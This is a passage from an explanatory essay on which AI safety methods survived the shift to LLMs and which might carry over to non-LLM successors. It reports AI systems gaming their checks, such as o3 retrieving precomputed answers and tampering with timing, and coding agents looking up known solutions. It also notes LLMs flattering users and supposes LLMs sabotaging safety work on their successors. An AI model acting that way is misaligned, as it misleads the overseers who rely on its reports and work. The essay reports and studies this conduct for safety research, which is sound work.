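Funders outside the companies support a wider range of work. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has paid for studies of how training LLMs on narrow tasks makes them misbehave more generally. It has also funded work on safe reinforcement learning and on "assistance games", which model how a machine can learn what a person wants. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) funds alignment research through its Alignment Project. AISI's *Learning Theory* describes one of the project's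 research areas, which is how training shapes a system's behaviour in new situations. This is a problem for any system that learns. Arb Research also names ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research, among the organisations involved in guaranteed-safe AI.

These examples show that a researcher can get money for work that doesn't assume LLMs, but not how much of this work gets funded. The listings name each agenda's funders but only occasionally give an amount. A funder can also invite every kind of proposal and still receive mostly proposals about LLMs, because those are the systems most applicants know how to study.

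## What happened to safety research when LLMs displaced earlier approaches?

Until about 2020, many safety researchers studied agents that played simple games, or worked on abstract mathematics. Most now study LLMs. This shift is the only real test so far of what safety research survives a change of approach.

In 2018, before LLMs displaced earlier approaches, the machine learning researcher Jon Gauthier warned of a "paradigmatic gap". He had just attended an AI safety workshop organised by Open Philanthropy, and he thought many researchers assumed that solutions developed for existing systems would also work on much more powerful ones. He feared that these solutions would be "fatally attached" to the technology of the day.

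### Horse manure and nine assumptions

Gauthier compared safety research to dealing with horse manure in 1890s New York. The city had over 100,000 horses, and their waste attracted flies that spread typhoid. New York could hardly ban its main means of transport, so a sensible engineer would have worked on removing the waste. Then cars replaced horses and the problem went away, but cars brought new dangers that nobody had prepared for, such as exhaust fumes. Pedestrians risked being run over both before and after the change, but an airbag would not help against a runaway horse. A change of technology can therefore make safety work useless either by removing the problem or by making the solution ineffective while the problem remains.

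He then listed nine assumptions behind the AI of 2018 and guessed that most would be obsolete within decades. The verdicts in the table are rough, and several could reasonably be reversed.

| Assumption in 2018 | LLM-based systems in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers train a system first and release it afterwards | Mostly holds, though agents can keep notes as they work |
| Reinforcement learning, in separate time steps | Holds, and matters more than it did for early LLMs |
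| Training data come from an unchanging source | Partly holds; in reinforcement learning the data change as the model does |
| Agents choose from a fixed set of actions | Holds narrowly; an LLM picks each token from a fixed vocabulary but can build almost any text or program |
| The designer specifies in advance what each action does | No longer holds for agents that write and run code |
| Systems learn through many small changes to their weights | Holds |
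| A model is a fixed set of adjustable numbers | Holds, though many systems also look things up |
| Systems pursue separate tasks or objectives | Partly holds; one model does many tasks, but training often scores it on them separately |
| Probability theory is the framework for learning | Partly holds; LLMs output probabilities, but few developers design them around explicit probabilistic reasoning |

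Five of the nine hold at least roughly, three hold in part, and one clearly does not. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a recent LLM, describes training methods that a reinforcement learning researcher from 2018 would recognise nearly in full. The model makes several attempts at each prompt and earns a reward for each success, minus a deduction if that attempt is much longer than other successful ones. Gauthier's "decades" have not yet passed, but the field still uses the kind of methods he compared to horses.

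### Learning from human comparisons

The best-known technique for specifying rewards for systems whose work people cannot constantly check became a standard part of training LLMs. Gauthier had given this as an example of a safety problem that might become irrelevant.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents on tasks that people can recognise but can't easily define. Nobody has a neat formula for a good backflip, for example. In their method, a person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores to get a total, *R*. The predicted chance that the person prefers clip A to clip B is

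*P*(A preferred) = exp(*R*ᴬ) / [exp(*R*ᴬ) + exp(*R*ᴮ)]

If the reward model's scores total 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B, it predicts that the person will choose A about 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns higher probability to the person's actual choices. Meanwhile, the agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the scores as its reward, and the next clips come from its latest behaviour.

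With 700 comparisons, simulated robots did nearly as well as robots that trained on the true score. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, agents matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games but never got past the first level of Q*bert. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

Five years later OpenAI used the method on GPT-3, an LLM that was good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. Christiano and Leike worked on both projects. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the LLM practised answering prompts and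 learned from the reward model's scores. The last two steps are the 2017 method with written answers in place of video clips. OpenAI added the imitation step and started with a pretrained model, whereas the Atari agents had started from nothing.

The contractors preferred the new model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time when both had 175 billion weights. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the full-size GPT-3. When an answer was supposed to use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. InstructGPT was no less biased on two standard tests. Contractors who had supplied no training data liked it about as much as those who had, so the model hadn't just learned the tastes of a few people.

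Reinforcement learning from human feedback clearly carried over from earlier approaches to LLMs, but this is mainly evidence that the method was useful. Companies adopted it because it made a product people wanted to use. Its weakness also carried over, because a reward model learns what people approve of, which may differ from what is true or good for them. When Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model only on clips from the start of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. LLMs trained on human ratings have learned to flatter their users.

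### Reward hacking, from a boat race to coding agents

The Pong agent was reward hacking, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) attributed to giving a system the wrong objective. The most famous case appeared later that year in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). An agent was supposed to win a boat race in the computer game CoastRunners and earned points for hitting green blocks along the way. Instead of finishing the race, it went in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly (DeepMind, 2020).

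LLM agents do much the same with software. In one test in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. Its program retrieved the answer the scoring system had already worked out and interfered with the timing so that it seemed to take almost no time. o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another set, where it could read all of the scoring code.

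METR argues that the boat couldn't tell it was cheating, because it knew nothing about races or what people wanted from one. That argument doesn't apply to o3. When the evaluators asked it whether the plan for its fast program fitted the user's intentions, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On one task, o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs, and in 14 of 20 when the instructions asked it not to reward hack, a difference too small to mean much.

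*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects newer cases. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one coding test. The software company Cursor had an AI auditor examine 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max, and concluded that the model had looked up a known solution in 63 percent of the successful ones. Rogero wrote the report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit co-founded by Yudkowsky that wants governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, so MIRI has a reason to pick alarming examples. But the numbers come from other organisations, and Rogero also says that studies have produced conflicting results on whether more capable models cheat more often.

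Reward hacking persisted after the move to LLMs and arguably got worse, but the remedies changed almost completely. Developers now have one model read another's written reasoning for signs of cheating. Anthropic has also had some success with "inoculation prompting", which means telling a model during training that reward hacking is allowed. A model that then cheats is following instructions, so it doesn't learn to defy them. Neither remedy could have worked on the boat-racing agent, which couldn't read or write. Gauthier made a very similar point about collisions, which remained a danger after horses were replaced, though the old precautions fell out of use.

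### Circuits in image and language networks

Interpretability kept more of its methods through the same change. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, were studying a network that recognised objects in photographs. They traced small groups of connected units, which they called circuits. They found, for example, that one unit responded to cars because it received strong positive input from units that detected windows in the upper part of its view and units that detected wheels in the lower part.

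Olah then helped to found Anthropic, where his team looked for circuits in transformers. They found "induction heads", which find where the current word last appeared and predict that the same word will follow it again. If a story has already mentioned Mr Dursley, an induction head helps the model to predict "Dursley" after the next "Mr". By 2025 the team could follow some two-step reasoning in a commercial LLM. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found that it internally represented Texas before answering "Austin".

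The basic strategy carried over from image networks to language models because both consist of weights and activity that a researcher can measure, but the techniques needed more work. A researcher can generate a picture that strongly activates a unit in an image network and look at it, but there is no equally direct method for text. The transformer's attention mechanism, which moves information between words, also required new mathematics. Language models shared the problem that sparse coding is meant to solve, which is that a single unit can respond to unrelated things. Researchers had already found units in image networks that responded to both cats and cars.

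### Gridworlds and penalties for side effects

Gauthier's example of research that might not last was *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of test environments from DeepMind. Each environment is a grid of at most ten squares by ten that illustrates a safety problem. The agent can move in four directions and sees a reward, while a score hidden from it measures whether it behaved as people would want. The environments were meant as a minimal check, since an algorithm that misbehaves on a small grid probably can't be trusted anywhere more complicated.

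In one test environment, a box blocks the way to the goal. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that this route earns a visible reward of 45 and a hidden score of 35, while a slightly longer route that leaves the box movable earns 43 on both. Two leading agents of 2017 learned to collect the visible reward and did badly on the hidden score. Leike and colleagues expected this because neither agent was designed to handle the problem.

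Once researchers could give LLMs realistic jobs, they had much less reason to study agents on grids, though the grids have had a small revival. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rewrote them as text and gave them to LLMs without explaining the goals or the rules. In one grid, taking a shortcut loses points only if a supervisor is present, but all four models took it whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged a visible reward of about 28 and a hidden score of about 13. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller LLMs on the visible reward, the gap between visible reward and hidden score widened.

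Some of their other results are harder to interpret. On a grid modelled on the boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares instead of completing laps. This resembles what the CoastRunners boat did, but GPT-5-mini earned less visible reward than a model that went round the course properly, so it may just have been playing badly. Another model did very well on the test of whether an agent lets people interrupt it, because it mistook the square that switched it off for something to collect. Results from a grid that works well for testing simple agents can be misleading for an LLM, because the LLM makes its own guesses about what the symbols mean.

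Penalties for side effects have fared worse than the grids. The aim was to stop an agent from breaking things that nobody had thought to mention in its reward. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) is one of the more careful proposals. Roughly speaking, it scores how easily the agent can reach a situation *s* as

reachability(*s*) = γᴺ

where *N* is the number of steps needed and γ is slightly below 1. With γ at 0.9, a situation three steps away scores 0.73 and an unreachable one scores 0. The penalty compares these scores with what they would have been if the agent had done nothing, and averages the losses over all situations. Pushing the box into a corner makes every situation with the box back in its place unreachable, so the agent pays for it. A move that the agent can undo in a step or two costs it much less, because the earlier situation is still close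 by.

On a small grid, a computer can list every situation and work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Nobody can do either for an agent that sends emails and edits files on the internet. Doing nothing is also a poor standard when it leads to a bad outcome. Leike and colleagues pointed out that an agent penalized for departing from that standard might finish its task and then undo the benefits, to bring the world back to how it would have been. No leading LLM developer seems to train agents with such a penalty. The penalties in *MiMo-V2.6* are for long answers, formatting errors and misuse of software tools.

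The 2018 penalty's definition of a side effect has lasted better than its formula. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) is about pricing the risks of AI agents, much as an insurer would. It counts an action as having a side effect if it changes something outside the agent, compared with taking no action, and the agent can't quickly and freely reverse the change. Its examples include payments, emails and database entries. This is similar to the thinking behind the 2018 penalty, but a contract lists in advance which things count, so there is no need to consider every possible situation.

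### MIRI's mathematics

MIRI's researchers tried to avoid depending on any particular kind of AI. In the institute's 2014 research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein asked what good reasoning would be for any very capable machine. One subject was logical uncertainty. A system might have all the rules of arithmetic but not enough time to compute the trillionth digit of π, so it needs a sensible way to assign probabilities to facts that those rules already determine. Another subject was Vingean reflection, or how a system can trust a smarter successor whose actions it can't predict in detail.

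MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) describes the purpose of these results as "deconfusion", or learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. MIRI never expected them to be instructions for building a safe AI. Yudkowsky's comparison was with people trying to reach the Moon before anyone has discovered Newton's mechanics. Gauthier, too, thought the philosophical side of safety research would survive a change of approach, and he cited a published evaluation of MIRI's programme as an example of how to think about research that might survive.

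Alongside this work, MIRI started a second programme in 2017 to find a replacement for gradient descent, which trains almost every neural network by making small changes to its weights. Its researchers thought an AI trained this way would be too opaque to align, and they wanted a method people could understand from the start. They kept most of the details secret. By the end of 2020 they had given up on it as their main effort. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He was not sure whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard or the team had done the work badly, but progress was too slow given how soon they expected powerful AI.

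MIRI later gave its original mathematical research lower priority. It announced that it had made policy and public communication its top priorities in 2023, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and partly because politicians and the public were more willing to listen than it had thought. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives these reasons more bluntly, as growing pessimism about solving alignment in time and growing hope for an international agreement. In June 2024, MIRI said its agent foundations team would leave to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, no longer expected significant results soon enough.

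The reason given in each of these explanations is that time was running out, not that LLMs had proved the mathematics wrong or irrelevant. A theory of how to reason about unknown digits of π applies to an LLM as much as to anything else, and a few people, such as Vanessa Kosoy, still work on such theories. One reader of the 2024 announcement thought the research should be ready for a time when AI could help with it. That looks more reasonable now that LLM-based systems can settle famous mathematical problems, although proving a theorem is different from knowing which theorem would make AI safer.

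This episode also shows that founders don't always cling to their methods. After about three years, Yudkowsky and Soares dropped a programme they had designed and publicly called it a failure. But their standing still mattered, because the mathematicians lost their institutional home when the two founders lost confidence in the work, regardless of what the mathematicians thought of it.

### What the survivors had in common

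Learning from comparisons requires only that people can tell which of two outputs is better and that the system can learn from a score. Atari agents and LLMs both meet these requirements. Reward hacking can happen in any system that learns from an imperfect score, and circuit analysis needs a network whose weights and activity researchers can inspect. The penalties for side effects needed a list of every situation and a reliable forecast of what would happen if the agent did nothing. Those requirements failed along with the assumption that a designer knows in advance what each action will do, the only one on Gauthier's list that has clearly failed. His practice of checking which assumptions a method needs therefore held up better than his main example. It would have been a fair guide to a method's chances if anyone had known which assumptions would fail.

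MIRI's mathematics made the fewest assumptions of any of these approaches, but that wasn't enough for it to do well. The methods that did well also gave results on LLMs quickly, and learning from comparisons made money. It helped that Christiano, Leike and Olah, who had worked on games, robots and images, took their ideas with them when they moved to language models. How widely people use these research programmes today therefore reflects commercial value and personal careers as well as scientific merit.

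These few cases don't show what share of earlier safety research survived the move to LLMs. People remember learning from comparisons because it became important, and nobody has followed up every safety paper from 2017. The researchers who moved to LLMs also chose which old problems to keep working on, so some useful ideas may have disappeared because nobody tried them.

The change was also a mild one, because developers before and after it trained neural networks by gradient descent and often used reinforcement learning. The main novelty was pretraining the network on a vast amount of text. This made some safety work easier, because people can read what an LLM writes and tell it in plain words what they want. If a successor kept gradient descent but gave up text, researchers could still inspect its weights, but they might lose the remedies for reward hacking that depend on written reasoning.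 A successor without gradient descent would test today's safety methods much more severely, and the move from Atari agents to LLMs gives almost no evidence of how they would do.

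## What would carry over to an AI that is not an LLM?

Carry-over is the share of a safety result's value that remains when researchers apply it to a different AI approach. It depends on whether the new system supplies what the safety method needs. The published designs for two possible successors to LLMs are clear enough to check this. A world-model planner like LeCun's predicts what its actions will lead to and picks the plan that best meets its objective. An experience-trained agent like the ones Silver and Sutton want learns mainly from the rewards it receives as it acts.

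### What each method needs from the system

Nobody has built either system on the scale of a leading LLM, so the answers in the table are rough.

| Method | What it needs | World-model planner | Experience-trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of behaviour | A situation to put the system in, and a way to recognise bad behaviour | Yes, but not through written questions | Yes, but results go out of date if the agent keeps learning |
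| Training methods | Outputs that people can judge, and a system that learns from their judgements | Partly, if judgements help to set the cost function | Yes |
| Interpretability | Weights and activity to measure, and a way to label the findings | Measurements yes, labels with difficulty | Measurements yes, labels with difficulty |
| Reading written reasoning | Reasoning in words | No | Only if the agent starts from an LLM |

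Tests of behaviour depend least on LLMs, because testers only have to watch what a system does. They can give an agent a task with a loophole to find out whether it will cheat, whatever kind of program it is. The software that runs such tests by the thousand would also need little change.

The test material would carry over less well, because much of it is written questions and scenarios. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI, points out that an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous movement. A text filter doesn't check whether a robot arm can stop in time or whether somebody is in its way. The survey calls for tests in which the system acts, its surroundings respond, and it has to act again.

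A test that works on LLMs can also fail to predict how other kinds of AI behave. For example, a questionnaire might reliably identify LLMs that flatter their users, but a system that learned in a different way might give the same answers and behave quite differently. An agent that never stops learning is even harder to test, because it may lack a dangerous skill during the test and figure it out a few days later. Byrnes makes this point about continuous learning in *Foom & Doom 1*.

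Training methods need a system that learns from people's judgements. An experience-trained agent does this readily, and learning from human comparisons began with agents of that kind. A planner's behaviour depends on its cost function, so people's judgements would have to enter there. For example, engineers could train a network *D* to predict how strongly people would disapprove of a situation, and add it to the cost:

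*C* = ‖*ŝ*ₜ − *g*‖² + λ*D*(*ŝ*ₜ)

As before, *ŝ*ₜ is the situation the plan is expected to lead to, *g* is the goal, and λ sets how much disapproval counts. The planner would then avoid plans that people dislike, as long as *D* is right about situations nobody has rated. Other training methods wouldn't carry over to either system. For example, developers can train an LLM to confess at the end of a task if it cut corners, but these systems couldn't confess because they don't make statements.

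Many alignment papers report experiments rather than techniques. In one common kind, a team trains a model to pursue a hidden aim and other teams try to discover it. In another, researchers let a model learn to cheat at programming tasks and check whether it starts misbehaving elsewhere. Anyone could repeat these experiments on any system they can train, and LLM coding agents could do much of the work. The results might differ, but the questions and designs would still be useful.

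Interpretability needs a network whose activity researchers can measure, which both successors would have. Sparse coding may also work on them, because a general-purpose system doesn't need all its knowledge for any one task, so only a small part of it should be active at a time, whatever the design. But researchers also have to find out what each active pattern stands for. In an LLM they can read the passages that trigger it most strongly, while in a robot they might have only hours of video and joint angles.

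Systems trained on data about the same world may come to represent it in similar ways. If they do, engineers could train a translator that turns an unfamiliar network's activity into an LLM's representations, and then into English. Researchers have already translated between different models' representations of text without giving the translator any matched examples.

Reading a model's written reasoning is the method that depends most on the model being an LLM. A planner searches through lists of numbers, and learning only from rewards gives an agent no push toward reasoning in English.

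### Help from aligned LLMs

Research on LLMs carries over directly when people reuse its methods or repeat its experiments on a new system. It can also carry over indirectly, because LLMs may help to build whatever replaces them. An LLM with aims of its own could sabotage the safety work on its successor, or steer the successor towards those aims. Preventing that would be valuable even if nobody used the same methods on the successor.

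An LLM that isn't scheming could still do poor safety work on a new AI system. The safety of such a system is hard to check, so people would rely on the LLM to try its best even when they can't easily judge its work, and to admit when it has failed. Training LLMs to do this is therefore among the most useful ways to prepare for an AI that is not an LLM. But a diligent and honest LLM is also better at inventing that AI, which would leave less time to prepare.

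Byrnes doubts that LLMs will invent their successor. The mathematical results of 2026 make that possibility harder to rule out, although finding a new way to learn is a different task from proving a theorem. Byrnes also says he might not care much even if LLMs did it by themselves, because most alignment researchers already work on the period before that happens and he worries about the period after.

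"Not an LLM" also covers a wide range of systems. An LLM that picks up most of its skills by writing to a memory store would be very similar to today's systems, and most present methods should work on it. A system that learned to pursue goals before it learned much about the world would be very different from them. The case for direct carry-over assumes that people can train the new system to do specific things, and that it is at least as capable as current LLMs but not vastly superhuman.

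### Recurrent and diffusion language models

Several teams have tested direct carry-over by taking interpretability methods designed for transformers and trying them on other networks. A transformer can look back at every earlier word when it predicts the next one. A recurrent network keeps a summary of fixed size, called its state, and updates it at each word. In simplified form, the state after *n* words is

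*h*ₙ = *a*ₙ*h*ₙ₋₁ + *b*ₙ

where *a*ₙ controls how much of the old summary to keep and *b*ₙ is what the latest words add. In two newer designs, Mamba and RWKV, recurrent networks predict text about as well as transformers of the same size.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three methods on these designs. One was steering. They gave each model multiple-choice answers that showed a behaviour, such as an instinct for self-preservation, and answers that showed the opposite. They then averaged the network's activity, *x*, over each set and took the difference:

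*v* = mean(*x* with the behaviour) − mean(*x* without it)

Adding a multiple of *v* to the activity pushes a model towards the behaviour, and subtracting it pushes the model away. This steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 15 percentage points in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights, and by at most 20 points in a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. It hardly affected flattery or refusals in either model.

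The researchers had expected recurrent networks to be easier to steer, because all information from earlier text has to pass through the compressed state. Steering the state as well as the activity increased the effect only slightly. Steering could still change a model's output dramatically. For example, a vector made by subtracting "Write in English" from "Use French" led RWKV to tell a story in French.

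Their most safety-relevant test was a simple lie detector. They trained models to answer questions correctly if the name Alice appeared and incorrectly if the name Bob appeared. They then trained a probe, a simple formula applied to the network's activity, to predict the correct answer on easy Alice questions, and tested it on hard Bob questions, where the model had learned to give false answers. On their scale, 1 means the probe always favors the correct answer and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. One of the simplest probes averaged 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer over eleven kinds of question, so the method carried over. Its weaknesses also carried over, since on both models the probe was almost perfect on questions about the sentiment of a text but little better than chance on questions about squaring numbers.

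The third method reads a provisional prediction of the next word from each of a network's layers, and it also worked in both designs. Paulo and colleagues did not try circuit tracing, which requires more detailed knowledge of how a network's parts fit together.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, did trace one, and they also compared what the two designs represent. They took a small transformer and a small Mamba model and trained sparse autoencoders, the networks that do sparse coding, on every layer of both. They ran a million tokens of text through the models and looked for the Mamba pattern that rose and fell most closely with each transformer pattern:

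ρᵢ = maxⱼ correlation(*u*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ)

Here *u*ᵢ is the strength of the transformer's pattern *i* at each token, and *v*ⱼ is the same for Mamba's pattern *j*. The best matches averaged 0.74. For comparison, the same procedure gave 0.76 for two transformers of the same design trained from different random weights, and 0.81 for two autoencoders trained on the same transformer. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the average only slightly more than retraining the same design did.

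The closest matches were mostly simple patterns that respond to a single word, digit or punctuation mark. More complex patterns usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. The patterns safety researchers most want to find, such as an intention to deceive, are likely to be complex. The two models had also learned from the same text, which may account for much of the similarity.

Researchers traced a circuit in Mamba that is its version of the induction heads in transformers. Mamba has no attention mechanism, but it uses nearly the same procedure. The main difference is that Mamba tends to record information about a word one position late, which the researchers could not explain. Someone who assumed that the two designs matched exactly would have looked for that information in the wrong place.

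Diffusion language models start with a text made of blanks and fill it in over many steps, in any order. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two of these models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, and on two ordinary LLMs of matching size. They write that moving the method to diffusion models was "not plug-and-play". They had to decide whether to collect activity from the blanks or from the words already filled in, and whether to steer every position or only the blanks.

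With those choices made, steering often worked better than it does in LLMs. They scored it as

*S* = *C* + 0.3*P*

where *C* is how much more of the intended concept appeared in the text and *P* is the improvement in fluency, which is negative if the text got worse. In the deepest layer they tested, one diffusion model scored 0.38 and its matching LLM scored −0.02. In a middle layer the LLM was slightly ahead, at 0.14 to 0.11. The diffusion model also received a push at each of 30 steps, while the LLM generated its text in a single pass, so part of the advantage may come from having more chances to intervene.

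A new design might even make interpretability easier. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model whose predictions all pass through a layer of explicit concepts. Its developers chose diffusion over the usual word-by-word method because it suited this aim better. For example, if someone turns a concept up, a diffusion model can express it wherever it fits in the text, while an ordinary LLM has to express it in the next word.

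These systems are all still language models trained by gradient descent on large amounts of text. The results are good evidence that interpretability doesn't depend on the transformer, but much weaker evidence about a system that learns from video or from rewards.

### Robots and world models

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) took the methods further from text by applying them to six robot models. Five of these turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, while the sixth, a small model called ACT, uses no language. The experiments covered more than 420,000 task attempts, nearly all in simulation.

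Researchers recorded a model's activity while it did one task, then forced that activity into the same model while it faced a different scene with a different instruction. π₀.₅ repeated the movements of the first task in 99.6 percent of 1,968 attempts, and SmolVLA did so about half the time. The researchers then replayed activity in a real robot arm after moving the object 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials the arm went to the old position, where it picked up the wrong block or closed its hand on empty air. The models had apparently learned a path to a place and little about the object. This is useful to know before a robot works near people, and the technique came from research on language models.

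Sparse coding needed more care. Robot models plan a short burst of movement at once, and Grant and colleagues tried averaging π₀.₅'s activity over the 50 parts of each burst. The averaged version kept more than 95 percent of the variation in the activity, normally an excellent result, but putting it back into the model cut the success rate from 89.9 percent to 3.3 percent. The same averaging did not affect SmolVLA. In OpenVLA, inserting an autoencoder at any layer but the last cut success to zero, because OpenVLA picks its movements from a fixed list and a small error selects the wrong one. The usual measure of quality did not reveal these failures, which the researchers found only by having the robots attempt the tasks.

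Five of the six robot models contain a part that first learned from text and images, so they fall somewhere between LLMs and non-LLMs. V-JEPA 2, Meta's world model, is a clearer example of a non-LLM because it learned from video alone. *Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) points out that V-JEPA 2 has no built-in way to turn its representations back into anything a person can look at, whereas a model that predicts pixels produces a picture that someone can check.

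Liu used a very simple probe to replace each of V-JEPA 2's representations with the nearest of eight symbols, then compared the symbols for pairs of video categories that differed mainly in one respect, such as the angle of a grasp or the shape of an object. The symbols differed far more than chance would produce, but they carried only 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information about the category. Telling two equally common categories apart perfectly takes one bit, so the best result was about 12 percent of what was possible. Liu thinks V-JEPA 2 represents different actions in largely shared terms. Eight symbols may also be too few to capture what the model represents. This small study by one person shows how early this work still is.

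Liu also raises a problem with translating a network's activity into English. If researchers attach a language model to a world model and it produces a fluent description, they can't easily tell how much of the description came from the world model and how much the language model added from its own training. The description might be most persuasive on subjects the world model represents least well.

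There is also a practical reason to expect developers to choose planners that work without pictures, which are harder to inspect. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, V-JEPA 2's planner takes about 16 seconds to choose an action, while a comparable planner that generates pixels takes about 4 minutes. A company that wanted pictures its engineers could check would have to accept a planner about fifteen times slower. *VJEPA* (2026) also cites results in which planning without pictures matched or beat planning with them, especially where rewards were rare or missing.

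None of these experiments involves a large agent that learned mainly from experience, which is the kind of system Byrnes fears most, so we have the least evidence about it.

### Byrnes's case for little carry-over

Byrnes expects the first superintelligence to be brain-like AGI, a system that uses learning algorithms similar to those of the human brain. He starts from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar units. He thinks it more or less runs one general learning algorithm that starts out knowing nothing. Nobody yet understands how it works.

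He thinks a machine using the same algorithm would need very little computing power. He guesses that a person could train a human-level system from scratch on something like one gaming GPU, using a thousandth of the computation that went into the largest LLMs of 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²². One reader of his post estimates that 3 × 10²³ operations cost roughly $200,000, so such a training run would cost about $13,000. Tens of thousands of groups could then afford one, and governments that watched only large data centres would miss nearly all of them.

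He also expects the change to be abrupt. LLMs became useful quickly because they imitate human text, but he thinks going beyond imitation gets much harder once a system knows what people know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, but once it reached human level it would need little more to go far beyond it. He gives the example of deaf children in Nicaragua who created a grammatical language without having one around them, whereas an LLM trained on text without grammar would not invent grammar. He therefore expects at most two years between a brain-like system that seems irrelevant and a superintelligent one, and doesn't rule out getting from one to the other in a single training run.

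In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says that such a system would be much harder to align than an LLM and more prone to scheming, but he leaves the argument to a sequel. His replies to LeCun and to Silver and Sutton give part of his reasoning, which is that an agent trained on rewards doesn't pick up human habits the way an LLM does.

If Byrnes is right on all of these points, most of the case for carry-over fails, because hardly anyone would get to use the methods. Researchers could not repeat years of LLM experiments on a system that seemed unimportant until shortly before it became superintelligent. The new system could not do the work for them either. Byrnes thinks an unaligned AI would at best try to impress the people checking its alignment research, and people have often been impressed by wrong ideas. He expects that by the time the AI could make a real contribution, it would find inventing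 superintelligence easier than solving alignment.

### Would weaker versions come first?

The main objection in the comments on Byrnes's post comes from Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher. He argues that people will build a weak, inefficient version of any new approach before a good one, and will run it on the largest computers available because that is where it will first be worth using. He expects someone with a huge cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Developers could also combine the new method with LLMs, or train it partly on human data, and either would make progress more gradual.

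He questions the comparison with AlphaZero as well. A tenfold increase in computation seems to have raised Go programs by roughly two to four standard deviations, a standard deviation being a measure of how widely human players differ in skill. Take a good player to be 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program to be 7.5 above it. If each tenfold increase is worth *k* standard deviations, closing the gap multiplies the computation by

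10^(5.5/*k*)

With *k* at 3, that is about 68 times as much. Greenblatt's own estimate is 30 to 300 times. For AI that matches top human experts in general, he expects *k* to be closer to 1.2, which would make the factor almost 40,000. A group with one GPU could not quickly get that much more computation.

Byrnes accepts that early versions will be worse. He expects few people to notice them, because they won't do anything impressive that LLMs can't already do, and he thinks very little work may remain once they become impressive. He also thinks mixing in imitation would hurt, because if Alice repeated whatever Bob said in the same situation, she would stop asking what he meant and would learn less. Greenblatt replies that it doesn't matter whether the process counts as imitation or prediction, as long as human data helps the system move more smoothly through the range of human ability.

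Another commenter argued that evolution improves a design through small changes, each of which has to be useful. If the brain's method consists of, say, twenty such improvements, engineers who had found only some of them should already have something that works. The commenter conceded that one improvement might provide most of the value. Someone else replied that engineers copying a finished steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until they fit the last part.

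A further objection is based on the same networks used in the interpretability experiments. Mamba, RWKV and several other designs have matched the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that they are all limited by data and computation, and that a cleverer design would not change much. But as another reader pointed out, all of these designs learn to predict text, so the limit may come from that way of learning.

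In 2025, Greenblatt roughly estimated a 3 percent chance that a small team with few chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. He gave about a 10 percent chance that progress would jump by at least two years' worth before AI could fully automate AI research, and about a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would come basically from scaling LLMs. So the two men agree that a different approach could well matter in the end, and differ mainly over how much warning people would get.

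That difference largely determines how much of today's research would be useful. Greenblatt thinks researchers would have weaker versions of the new system to test, train and take apart, so they could find out which methods work on it. Byrnes thinks they would have to prepare before there was anything to experiment on. He recommends studying the brain now because it is the closest existing thing to such a system. He also wants researchers to work out sandbox testing protocols in advance, so even he expects behavioural tests to keep some of their value.

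## How should safety researchers divide their effort?

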